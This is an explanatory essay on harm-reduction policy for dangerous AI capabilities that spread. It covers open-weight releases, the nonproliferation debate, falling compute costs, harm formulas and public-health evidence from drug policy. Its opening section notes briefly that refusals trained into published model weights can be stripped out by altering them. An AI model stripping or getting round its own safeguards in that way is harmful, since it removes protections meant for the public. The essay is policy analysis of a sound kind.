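# Harm reduction for dangerous AI capabilities that cannot be kept from spreading

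## Why dangerous AI capabilities spread, and what harm reduction means

Harm reduction is a policy approach that aims to lower the total damage from a harmful activity while accepting that some people will continue it. Needle exchanges, the best-known example, make injecting drugs less dangerous without requiring anyone to stop. The main alternative, use reduction, aims for fewer users or less frequent use.

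In AI policy, the harm comes from people misusing capable models, for example to break into a power company's network or to work through the steps of growing a dangerous virus. Governments and developers can try to keep such capabilities from people who would misuse them. Harm reduction starts from the possibility that they will at least partly fail, and looks for measures that would still help. How likely they are to fail depends on how AI capabilities spread from one group to another, much of it through copies of the computer file that contains a model.

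### Weights, hosted models and open models

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that applies them to whatever the user types. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the weights little by little so that it predicts the text better. Everything the trained model can do, from translating French to finding flaws in software, depends on the weights.

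OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the cost of the computing used to train GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more, while copying the file costs almost nothing.

A developer can let people use a model through hosted access or by releasing it as an open-weight model. With hosted access, the model file stays on servers that the developer controls. Users send requests through a chat page or an application programming interface (API) and receive only the answers. The developer can charge for use, block requests for help with a nerve agent, require proof of identity, close accounts, and quickly repair safeguards that someone has broken. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, as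 Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. This benefits outside researchers, who can examine the model without asking permission, but the developer no longer controls what anyone does with it. Any refusals trained into the model are stored as numbers in the file, so users can remove them by changing those numbers.

Publication is irreversible for much the same reason. A developer can withdraw a hosted model by switching it off, but withdrawing a published one would mean finding every copy on every private drive, and each copy works without any contact with the developer. The people who plan the worst uses are the least likely to give up their copies when asked. Theft is similarly hard to reverse, though at first only the thief has the stolen copy. A developer can therefore be a releaser, the source from which a capability gets out,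 without having decided to release anything. A holder is anyone who ends up able to use the capability, whatever their intentions.

### The argument for access denial

The obvious response is access denial, which means trying to keep a capability from all dangerous actors indefinitely. Its advocates call it nonproliferation, after the treaties and controls that keep fissile material away from terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the case for it at length.

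They first claim that AI lowers the skill needed for a mass-casualty attack. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group with step-by-step guidance could do far worse, particularly with a pathogen, which keeps multiplying after its release. They also expect AI to lower the skill needed to attack power grids and water plants, which has so far required highly skilled operatives or a state.

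Defenders could use the same models, and Hendrycks and colleagues want the technology to spread widely where defence has the upper hand. They think defence lacks that advantage in these two fields. Cures take longer to develop than an epidemic takes to grow. The software that runs critical infrastructure can go for years or decades without a patch, because operators can't take it offline or because the company that wrote it no longer exists. The defender has to close every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Threats of retaliation can restrain a state, but terrorist groups are less predictable, so governments have to limit what such groups are able to do.

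That leads to three sets of controls. States would track advanced AI chips roughly as they track enriched uranium, through export licences, inspections and chips that report their own location. Developers would guard their weights against hackers and against employees who believe the technology should be free. Hosted models would have safeguards such as trained refusals, filters and identity checks. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist, since one publication would defeat the other measures. They consider security against a superpower's spies implausible, and aim instead to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders.

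### Toner's reply

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the premises. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society currently has no reliable way to stop them. But she rejects the conclusion because she thinks it confuses two kinds of target.

A policy can target either the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Frontier models need the largest computing clusters, which only a few organisations can afford, and they cost more with each generation. A fixed capability may be very expensive when it first appears, but it gets cheaper every year. Misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities, because a model that can guide a novice through making smallpox is just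 as dangerous when it is three generations behind the best.

Toner illustrates this with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb in which a weapon needs less and less uranium as technology advances. Inspectors would start by watching the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. For the same reason, she thinks chip export controls are useless against a person who stacks eight graphics processors in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

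The two sides agree more than this suggests. Toner's opponents describe nonproliferation as "not a permanent solution to malicious use" in the 14 April 2025 version of their paper, and value it for the time it gives policymakers to prepare, though Toner reads them as wanting to prevent the spread of misusable models indefinitely. Toner also favours delay, which lengthens what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The remaining dispute is over how long restrictions can hold without becoming too burdensome, which depends largely on how quickly the cost of reaching a given capability falls.

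Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is much less confident that gradual adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience with that kind of problem.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The best data concern the price of running a model. The research organisation Epoch AI took six benchmarks, or standard tests, of skills such as science knowledge, mathematics and coding. For each, it picked scores that leading models had reached and tracked the cheapest model that could match them over time. Companies sell model output by the token, a fragment of a word. In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, and Epoch credits it with 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions called GPQA Diamond. In December 2024, 21 months later, a small Microsoft model called Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens, about a three-hundredth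 of GPT-4's price.

Across all the tests and thresholds, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The median rose to 200-fold when it used only prices from January 2024 onwards. The data stop in February 2025, and Epoch is unsure whether the fastest declines will last.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, arrive at a much lower figure, 5- to 10-fold a year. They measured the cost of completing the whole test by multiplying the price of a token by the number of tokens each model used. Newer "reasoning" models write out a lot of intermediate work before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when tokens are cheap. They offer two further reasons for the gap. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025, which leaves out the technology's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and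 include almost ten times as many models per test.

The point about early years doesn't fit well, since Epoch AI found faster declines after January 2024. The point about tokens fits only partly. Epoch had left out reasoning models, and when it checked six of its trends against the full cost of the tests, the results were similar. In the worst case, the fall was 200-fold instead of 400-fold. The larger sample and the inclusion of reasoning models probably account for most of the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

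The disagreement matters less for policy than one might expect. Suppose a harmful task costs $10,000 in computing when a model first manages it. If the cost falls 5-fold a year, the task will cost $80 three years later. At 10-fold it will cost $10, and at Epoch's median rate 8 cents. None of these prices would deter anyone. But the pace varies with the level of skill. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. At 1.7-fold, the same task would still cost about $2,000 after three years. If dangerous skills follow that pattern, the cost of the newest ones will fall fastest.

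Over the same period, by contrast, the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, so the data are consistent with both parts of Toner's account.

None of these tests measures a dangerous skill directly, and prices may have fallen partly because sellers accepted thinner margins, which doesn't help an attacker who runs a model at home. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from better algorithms at about 3-fold a year. Running costs also matter only to someone who already has a model. A group that wants one nobody has published or leaked must train it, and the figures for training costs are older. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024)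 cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years, or about 4-fold a year.

### More actors reach a capability, and leaders reach the next one first

Pilz and colleagues build a small formal model of what falling costs do. A developer spends $i$ dollars on training. The price of hardware converts that money into a number of computing operations, $f_h(i)$, and the quality of the algorithms converts the operations into performance:

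$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

As both functions improve over time, a given performance $p$ requires a smaller investment $i$ each year (the access effect), and a given investment yields higher performance (the performance effect).

Suppose a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual each have a constant budget, and a dangerous capability appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. The large company reaches that level first. After further improvements, the mid-sized firm can train a model with the capability, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large company is well past that level and may have reached a second dangerous capability that nobody else has yet.

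In practice, leaders pull further ahead than this because they keep raising their budgets and keep their best methods secret. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. Followers also do better than in the formal model, because they don't have to train anything if a leader publishes its model's weights or someone steals them. An individual with the necessary hardware then gets the capability on the same day as a mid-sized firm.

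The performance effect is the more encouraging of the two. Dangerous capabilities will mostly appear first at a handful of identifiable companies, which governments can oversee and whose stronger models can find holes in software before weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues describe limits to this effect. Where performance hits a ceiling, followers catch up and the defensive advantage shrinks. In biology, even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a slightly weaker one. Some worrying tools also don't need a frontier budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did. Many groups could be able to build a weapons-relevant model of that size from the start.

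### Attackers and defenders

Holders of a dangerous capability would respond differently if a developer withheld the model. A sophisticated actor, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can find a substitute (another model or tool that serves the purpose well enough), and may also steal the weights or train its own model. An opportunistic actor attacks only if access is cheap and easy, so a refusal or an identity check may be enough to deter them. Defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software, hospital security teams and vaccine researchers, are also holders and can be worse off when access tightens.

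As costs fall, opportunistic attackers become able to do what only sophisticated ones could do before. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Restrictions on access therefore work mainly against opportunistic attackers, and for a limited time.

### What counts as harm reduction

The Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, defined harm reduction for tobacco policy in a way that also suits dangerous AI capabilities. According to the National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a harm reduction policy must explicitly assume that the undesired behaviour may continue, and must aim to lower the total adverse consequences, including those of the behaviour continuing.

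This leaves the choice of means open. Total harm is harm per use, times uses per user, times number of users, and reducing any of the three counts as harm reduction. The National Academies allow that a policy aimed purely at abstinence may lower total harm more than any other. Some writers on drug policy use the term more narrowly, for measures that protect people who continue to use drugs. In the broader sense, holding back a model for a year can be harm reduction if whoever does it expects the capability to spread eventually and plans for the damage. Pure access denial does not meet this condition, because it includes no plan for failure. Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to meeting it than their terminology suggests, since they want policymakers to use the time to stockpile protective equipment and harden infrastructure.

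The definition also counts the harms of control alongside the harms of misuse. The National Academies list spending on enforcement, the crime that enforcement can generate and a more intrusive state. Toner objects that serious nonproliferation would damage freedom. That damage would be another harm of control, and it has to be weighed against attacks that could kill thousands or millions of people.

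A policy meant to reduce harm may not do so, and the National Academies warn that theory alone usually isn't enough to predict whether one will succeed. They also hold that wrongly accepting a product as harm-reducing is a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting one. A regulator can take a wrongly accepted cigarette off the shelves, but nobody can recall published model weights, so the case for caution before a release is even stronger.

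## How total harm depends on the number of holders

The formula for total harm comes from the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter. The National Academies give their 2001 version as

$$\text{total harm} = \text{harmfulness (per use)} \times \text{intensity (per user)} \times \text{prevalence (of use)}$$

Prevalence is the number of users, and intensity is how often or how heavily each of them uses. MacCoun had already matched a strategy to each factor in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), and noted that a government can combine all three strategies.

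Because the factors multiply, cutting any one of them by 10% cuts total harm by 10% if the other two stay the same, which they often don't.

### Why the factors move together

According to the National Academies, lowering the harm per use can raise the number of users in three ways: some people start because the activity looks safer, some who would have quit continue, and some who had quit start again. People who never thought of quitting may also use more. All of these responses depend on how dangerous people believe the activity is, so a product that only seems safer can increase use without making each use less harmful.

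Risk compensation is a rise in risky behaviour because the behaviour has become safer. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster and follow the car in front more closely. In the most extreme version, called risk homeostasis, people adjust until they are back at their old level of risk. Most research on cars has found that drivers offset only part of the safety gain.

A modest rise in use can cancel the benefit of a weak measure, but not that of a strong one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a measure makes each use 40% less harmful and that total use rises 25% in response. Total harm is then 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 of what it was, a fall of 25%. Use would have to rise 67% to cancel the gain, because 1 / 0.6 is about 1.67. More generally, if harm per use falls by a fraction $r$, use must rise by a fraction $r/(1-r)$ to cancel the gain. That is 11% for a measure that removes a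 tenth of the harm per use, and 900% for one that removes nine-tenths.

Risk compensation works differently in AI misuse because the attacker doesn't bear the harm. A speeding driver may die in a crash, but a ransomware gang (criminals who lock up an organisation's files and demand payment) loses nothing when a hospital has to close its emergency department. If hospitals learn to restore their files within an hour, each attack earns the gang less. The gang might give up, or it might attack more hospitals to keep up its income, and we can't tell which from theory alone. Ordinary risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer, is more likely among those accountable for the risk. A hospital with good backups may spend less on keeping intruders out, and a developer that trusts its safeguards may release a more capable model.

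### The formula for AI misuse

For a dangerous AI capability, the formula becomes

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times a \times s \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of holders, $a$ the chance that a holder attempts an attack in a given year, $s$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ the damage from a success. Holders take the place of prevalence and attempts the place of intensity, while success and damage together make up harm per use. But every drug user uses drugs, whereas most holders of a dangerous AI capability will never attack anyone. The number of holders can grow a great deal with little effect on harm if the newcomers are harmless.

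Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used almost the same four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage. They estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack without AI, then estimated how each factor would change as models scored higher on two tests of hacking skill. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario. For the larger set, the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and a human expert checked them for implausible values.

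In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems at the time raised the estimated damage. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Still, modest effects on all four factors would multiply into a large one. A hypothetical 50% increase in each would make expected harm about five times as high. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes a similar point with fewer numbers. It rates a higher success rate as the best-supported effect of AI, and treats increases in attempts and severity as less certain effects that would compound it.

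An attack's chance of success is itself the product of its chances at each phase. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats a cyberattack as a chain of phases that must all succeed, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. If an attack has five phases and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. If AI help raises each chance to 80%, it succeeds 33% of the time, so a moderate improvement at every phase makes the attack about ten times as likely to work. A defender who then cuts the chance at just one phase from 80% to 10% brings the total back down to 4%.

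Anterola and colleagues also subtract the harm that attackers would have done without AI, which leaves the harm that AI adds. They then multiply this by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API and less than 1 for access restricted to trusted users, and it can exceed 1 for open weights. Their values for this factor are illustrative, and they say the evidence on release conditions is the weakest in their model. For biological attacks, they judge the evidence too thin to support any number.

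The number of attackers and how often they try are particularly hard to estimate. The experts consulted by Murray and colleagues disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit.

There are few bioweapon attempts to count. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which rates how much a language model's instructions would help someone build a bioweapon, takes its attempt rate from the number of mass murders in the United States, which was 30 in 2017, or about one for every 11 million residents. This rate could be too high, because most people who commit mass murder show no interest in pathogens, or too low, because some people who would use a pathogen might never attack anyone with a gun.

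The attempt rate may also change as a capability spreads. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky's argument that very few people both know how to make a bioweapon and want to use one. AI could give the skills to people who already have the motive. If so, the good behaviour of today's virologists is weak evidence of how later holders would behave, because someone who downloads a model has not gone through the years of training and supervision that filter out some dangerous people.

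### Expected attacks and the chance of at least one

The effect of adding holders depends on which of two quantities one cares about. Suppose each of the $N$ holders independently has the same chance, $p = a \times s$, of carrying out a successful attack in a given year. The expected number of successful attacks that year is $Np$, which doubles when the number of holders doubles.

The chance of at least one attack behaves differently. Each holder gets through the year without a successful attack with probability $1-p$, so all of them do with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is therefore

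$$1-(1-p)^N$$

which can't exceed 1 however many holders there are. The table shows both quantities for an invented $p$ of 0.001, or one in a thousand per year.

| Holders | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

When there are few holders, halving their number, say from 100 to 50, roughly halves both the average number of attacks a year and the chance of at least one. Going from 1,000 holders to 500 cuts the chance of at least one attack from 63% to 39%. Going from 10,000 to 5,000 prevents five attacks a year on average, but the chance of at least one stays above 99%.

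For ransomware, the expected number of attacks usually matters most. Each attack does its own damage, so cutting ten attacks to five prevents about half the damage, even though at least one attack was practically certain either way. For a pathogen that could kill a large part of humanity, the chance of at least one release matters far more than the expected number, because a second release adds little to the harm of the first. Restricting access to such a capability does the most good while few people have it.

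The table covers a single year, but most policies have to work for longer. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extends the formula to $y$ years by raising $1-p$ to the power $Ny$. The median wait for the first attack, the time within which an attack has a 50% chance of happening, is then about $0.7/(Np)$ years. Halving the number of holders doubles this wait, but adds much less time when there are many holders. With the same invented $p$, going from 10 holders to 5 lengthens the wait from 69 years to 139. Going from 10,000 to 5,000 lengthens it from 25 days to 51, which is not enough time to develop a vaccine.

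### Who loses access

The calculations so far treat every holder as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 10 sophisticated actors hold a capability, each with a 5% chance of a successful attack in a year, along with 10,000 opportunistic actors, each with a 0.001% chance. The sophisticated actors account for 0.5 expected attacks a year and the opportunistic ones for 0.1. A restriction that shut out every opportunistic actor would remove 99.9% of the holders but only a sixth of the expected attacks. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year would fall from 46% to 40%.

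If each opportunistic actor were ten times as likely to attack, with a 0.01% chance, together they would account for 1.0 expected attacks, twice as many as the sophisticated actors. The same restriction would then remove two-thirds of all expected attacks and reduce the chance of at least one attack from 78% to 40%.

All these probabilities are invented, but they show how much the case for restricting access depends on such estimates. Access restrictions mainly stop opportunistic actors, so their value depends on a very small probability that each person causes harm, multiplied by a very large number of people. Estimates of that probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which can be enough to reverse the conclusion.

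Drug policy has a real example of the same problem. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) compared two American data series on cocaine. Household surveys showed a sharp fall in the number of users, while hospital emergency rooms recorded a sharp rise in cases involving the drug. Both could be true because emergencies were rare even among users. In 1991, fewer than 4% of people who had used cocaine in the past year said they had sought emergency help for their drug use. Many light users could stop while the much smaller group at serious risk grew.

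Caulkins and Reuter add that a government's choice of target affects whom it tries to reach. A government that aims to reduce the number of users has a reason to concentrate on light users, whose behaviour is easiest to change. If it aims to reduce the quantity consumed, treating heavy users is probably the most cost-effective programme. An AI developer that judged a restriction by the number of people it kept out would make the same mistake as a government that targets the number of users.

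Better estimates would start with a description of the attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points to five tiers that the research organisation RAND uses for those who might steal model weights, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The second tier, for instance, is one person with solid security skills, a few weeks and up to $10,000.

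Zhang also surveyed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that few were this specific. One describes an attacker who has three months, a million dollars' worth of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Others refer only to "low-skilled" attackers or "terrorists", and several don't describe an attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little of this kind.

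### Where the simple model fails

The formula for the chance of at least one attack assumes that holders act independently, but a common cause can affect all of them at once. Suppose a new defence has a 50% chance of working. If it works, no attack succeeds, and if it doesn't, each holder has a 0.002 chance of success a year. The average chance per holder is still 0.001, and 1,000 holders still produce one expected attack a year. But the chance of at least one is now 43% instead of 63%, and adding holders can't raise it above 50%. The attacks also come in clusters, with none if the defence works and an average of two a year if it fails.

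If $p$ differs between holders, survival is less likely than if every holder had the same average $p$. In Sotos's extreme case, one holder is certain to attack, so an attack is certain however peaceful the rest are. Sotos argues that spreading $p$ around the same average always has this effect, but when the uncertainty is about something that all holders share, as with the new defence, it makes survival more likely.

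Attacks can also influence one another. After a first spectacular attack, people who would never have thought of it may copy it, which raises $a$ for everyone. An attack can have the opposite effect when it reveals a software flaw that the maintainers then fix. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores links between the phases of an attack. An attacker who is good at one phase will often be good at the next, so multiplying average success rates can understate the danger from the best attackers.

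The damage per attack varies too. In the example with 1.0 expected attacks from opportunistic actors and 0.5 from sophisticated ones, opportunistic actors carry out two-thirds of the attacks, but they do only a sixth of the damage if a sophisticated attack does ten times as much damage as an opportunistic one. Different kinds of damage are also hard to add up. Caulkins and Reuter thought it impossible to produce a single figure for drug-related harm, because no common unit covers both burglaries and battered children. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid the problem by defining catastrophic AI risk with separate thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and more than a billion dollars in damage.

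Finally, some holders are defenders, who lower the chance that other people's attacks succeed. Suppose a restriction prevents 20% of attempts but slows the people who fix software, so that the success rate of the remaining attempts rises from 20% to 30%. The restriction then increases expected harm by 20%, since 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

Supporters of open-weight release rely on this effect when they argue that more people with access means more people looking for flaws. Zhang doubts that the argument still holds for cybersecurity, because attackers still need only one flaw and current AI tools are too unreliable for defenders to trust in the systems that attackers most want to reach. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Either way, the effect of a release on total harm depends on how many holders attack, how many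 defend, and how quickly each group can act, as well as on how many holders there are.

### The vulnerable-world argument

The model's worst result comes when one successful attack is enough to ruin everything and very many people could carry one out. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines such a case, in which physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Any science student could have worked it out, and no government could have rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom regards this as luck.

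Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. He assumes that states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes in secret, that no world body can solve global problems, and that people's motives vary widely. In a large enough population, a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual.

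In this argument, a weapon can threaten civilisation either by being very destructive or by being easy to make. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. If almost anyone could make a city-destroying bomb, hundreds of separate attackers could together end civilisation, even though no single attacker could.

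Bostrom also explains why reducing the number of dangerous people, the apocalyptic residual, would help less than one might hope. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. He considers it about equally likely that the number is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of willing attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore be anywhere from one to more than a thousand. Halving the apocalyptic residual helps only if the number needed lies between the group's old and new sizes. A halving covers 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the possibilities are spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, it removes 5% to 10% of the risk, the same range Bostrom gives. Halving the number of holders at random would do no better, since it would also halve the number of dangerous ones.

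He makes an exception for the period when a technology is new and only a few specialists can use it. Screening the people who work in the relevant laboratories could then reduce the risk noticeably for several years and give society time to prepare. Toner hopes for a similar benefit from the adaptation buffer.

Bostrom sees two ways to limit the harm once the technology has spread. One is a protective technology that makes the attacks fail or reduces their damage. The other is policing thorough enough to stop nearly every attempt. He illustrates this with a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system because he considers them well known.

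Even this might not be enough when a single success is fatal, because the defence then has to be almost perfect and stay that way. Suppose that 10 attacks a year would otherwise succeed and that the police stop 99% of them. An average of 0.1 a year still get through, so the chance of at least one success is about 10% in any year and 63% over ten years.

There is disagreement about how close the world is to this situation. Sotos estimates the number of potential holders at about 180,000, by counting the people who wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, his formula would give a median survival time of 39 years. If the chance were one in a hundred million, the median would be almost 390 years. But he assumes that someone discovers a technique that could end civilisation, that all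 of these people could use it, and that it never fails. He treats defence as a way to reduce the number of people who really have the capability, though he expects defensive technology to lag behind.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage over time. In a reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series that shows this trend, whether with guns, poison, germs or computer hacking. The falling price of AI models doesn't establish the trend either, since it shows only that certain tasks are getting cheaper. Hanson also worries that policies designed around extreme cases will turn out badly. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

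Ordinary cybercrime is far from this limiting case. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the world economy absorbs that loss. Preventing a tenth of the damage would save about $50 billion a year, even if attacks still happened every day. An engineered pathogen could come much closer to the limit. Vaccines and protective equipment would move it further away if they kept a single release from becoming a global catastrophe, because society could then survive an occasional successful attack.

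## What public health shows about making use less harmful

Vaccines and protective equipment would make each attack less harmful without stopping anyone from attacking. Public health has decades of experience with such measures, mostly for drugs, cars and cigarettes. Researchers have studied how much damage these measures prevent and whether people respond by taking more risks, and the results are mostly good. But drug users and drivers want to avoid getting hurt, which gives them a reason to cooperate that an attacker lacks.

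### Clean needles and opioid treatment

Hepatitis C is a virus that damages the liver, and people who inject drugs catch it mainly by sharing needles. Needle programmes hand out sterile needles. Opioid agonist treatment replaces heroin and similar drugs with a prescribed long-acting opioid, usually methadone or buprenorphine, which reduces craving so people inject less often.

*Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission* (Platt, Minozzi and colleagues, 2017) pooled 28 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Across 12 studies of 6,361 people, those in opioid agonist treatment caught hepatitis C at half the rate of those not in treatment. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 37% to 60% lower.

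Needle programmes did less well. People who used them regularly had a 21% lower risk in the pooled estimate, but the interval ran from 61% lower to 61% higher, so it is unclear whether the programmes helped. People who had both services had a 74% lower risk, based on only three studies.

The needle programme results also differed by region. In Europe, regular use was associated with a 76% lower risk of hepatitis C. For North America, *HIV control programs reduce HIV incidence but not HCV incidence* quotes the same review as finding a 25% higher risk, with an interval wide enough to include a sizeable benefit. *Global review quantifies impacts of progress in reducing hepatitis C risks*, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, points to a difference in measurement. European studies tended to ask whether people used a sterile syringe for every injection, while many North American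 ones asked how often people visited a programme, and even weekly visitors can share needles between visits.

None of the 28 studies was a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the service. Platt and colleagues judged 17 of them to be at serious risk of bias and another seven at critical risk. They graded the evidence on opioid treatment as low quality, which on their scale means the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and the evidence on needles alone as very low. The evidence is still better than it was when Wright and Tompkins (2006), in *A review of the evidence for the effectiveness of primary prevention interventions*, judged methadone only marginally effective at preventing new hepatitis C infections.

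A programme can also work against one virus but not another. In Hai Phong, Vietnam, programmes for people who inject drugs reduced new HIV infections but not new hepatitis C infections. According to *HIV control programs reduce HIV incidence but not HCV incidence*, one likely reason is that a syringe contaminated with hepatitis C is 5 to 20 times as infectious as one contaminated with HIV. Reducing needle sharing without ending it may therefore slow HIV but still leave many chances to catch hepatitis C.

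There are far more data on deaths. *Association of Opioid Agonist Treatment With All-Cause Mortality* (Santo, Clark and colleagues, 2021) combined 36 studies of 749,634 people dependent on opioids. During treatment, people died at 47% of the rate they did outside it (confidence interval 42% to 53%). For drug-related deaths, the figure was 41%.

Part of that gap probably reflects who stays in treatment. Deaths from cancer were also 28% lower, even though methadone doesn't treat cancer. People who keep their clinic appointments may be healthier to begin with, although regular contact with doctors could help too. *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment* found a smaller gap in New South Wales, with 0.84 deaths per 100 person-years during treatment and 1.21 afterwards.

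Starting and stopping treatment can also be dangerous. Santo and colleagues found that death rates in the first four weeks on methadone were about twice as high as later in treatment, but found no such increase for buprenorphine. In the four weeks after people stopped treatment, their death rate was six times as high as during treatment. Some people presumably stop because they have already relapsed, but ending a service that people rely on can clearly put them at risk.

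Most of these data come from users of heroin or prescription opioids. Fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, has since spread through the North American drug supply, and *Duration of Methadone and Buprenorphine-Naloxone Treatment* reports that some patients and clinicians suspect the treatment works less well against it. Somewhat reassuringly, *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* cites studies in which people who had recently survived an overdose were less likely to die if they then started either drug. About 8.6% of people in this group die within a year.

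### Naloxone and supervised injection

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose, but somebody else usually has to give it because the person overdosing is unconscious. *Opioid overdose rates and implementation of overdose education and nasal naloxone distribution* (Walley, Xuan and colleagues, 2013) covers 19 Massachusetts towns and cities with many overdoses, from 2002 to 2009. Local agencies trained 2,912 drug users, relatives, friends and social service staff, in sessions that took as little as ten minutes, and gave them naloxone kits. The trainees later reported 327 rescues.

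The rate of fatal overdoses was 27% lower in places and years with up to 100 trainees per 100,000 residents than in those with no training, and 46% lower in those with more than 100. This pattern suggests a real effect, and so does its persistence when Walley and colleagues measured overdose deaths relative to cancer deaths, to allow for general changes in health care. But when they split the communities at the median enrolment rate, only the group with less training had a statistically significant fall.

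The programme did not stop the epidemic. *Why is it so hard to implement change?* reports that Massachusetts had 1,256 deaths from unintentional overdose in 2014, 57% more than in 2012. Naloxone could still have worked, if overdoses increased enough to outweigh the lives it saved.

Xuan, Walley and colleagues (2024), in *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, studied all 351 Massachusetts municipalities from 2013 to 2018. By then the state allowed pharmacies to dispense naloxone without an individual prescription, and pharmacies in 214 municipalities did so. Opioid deaths didn't drop when dispensing began, but from then on the death rate fell by 16% a year relative to the earlier trend. After three years at that pace, the rate would be about 40% lower than the earlier trend predicted.

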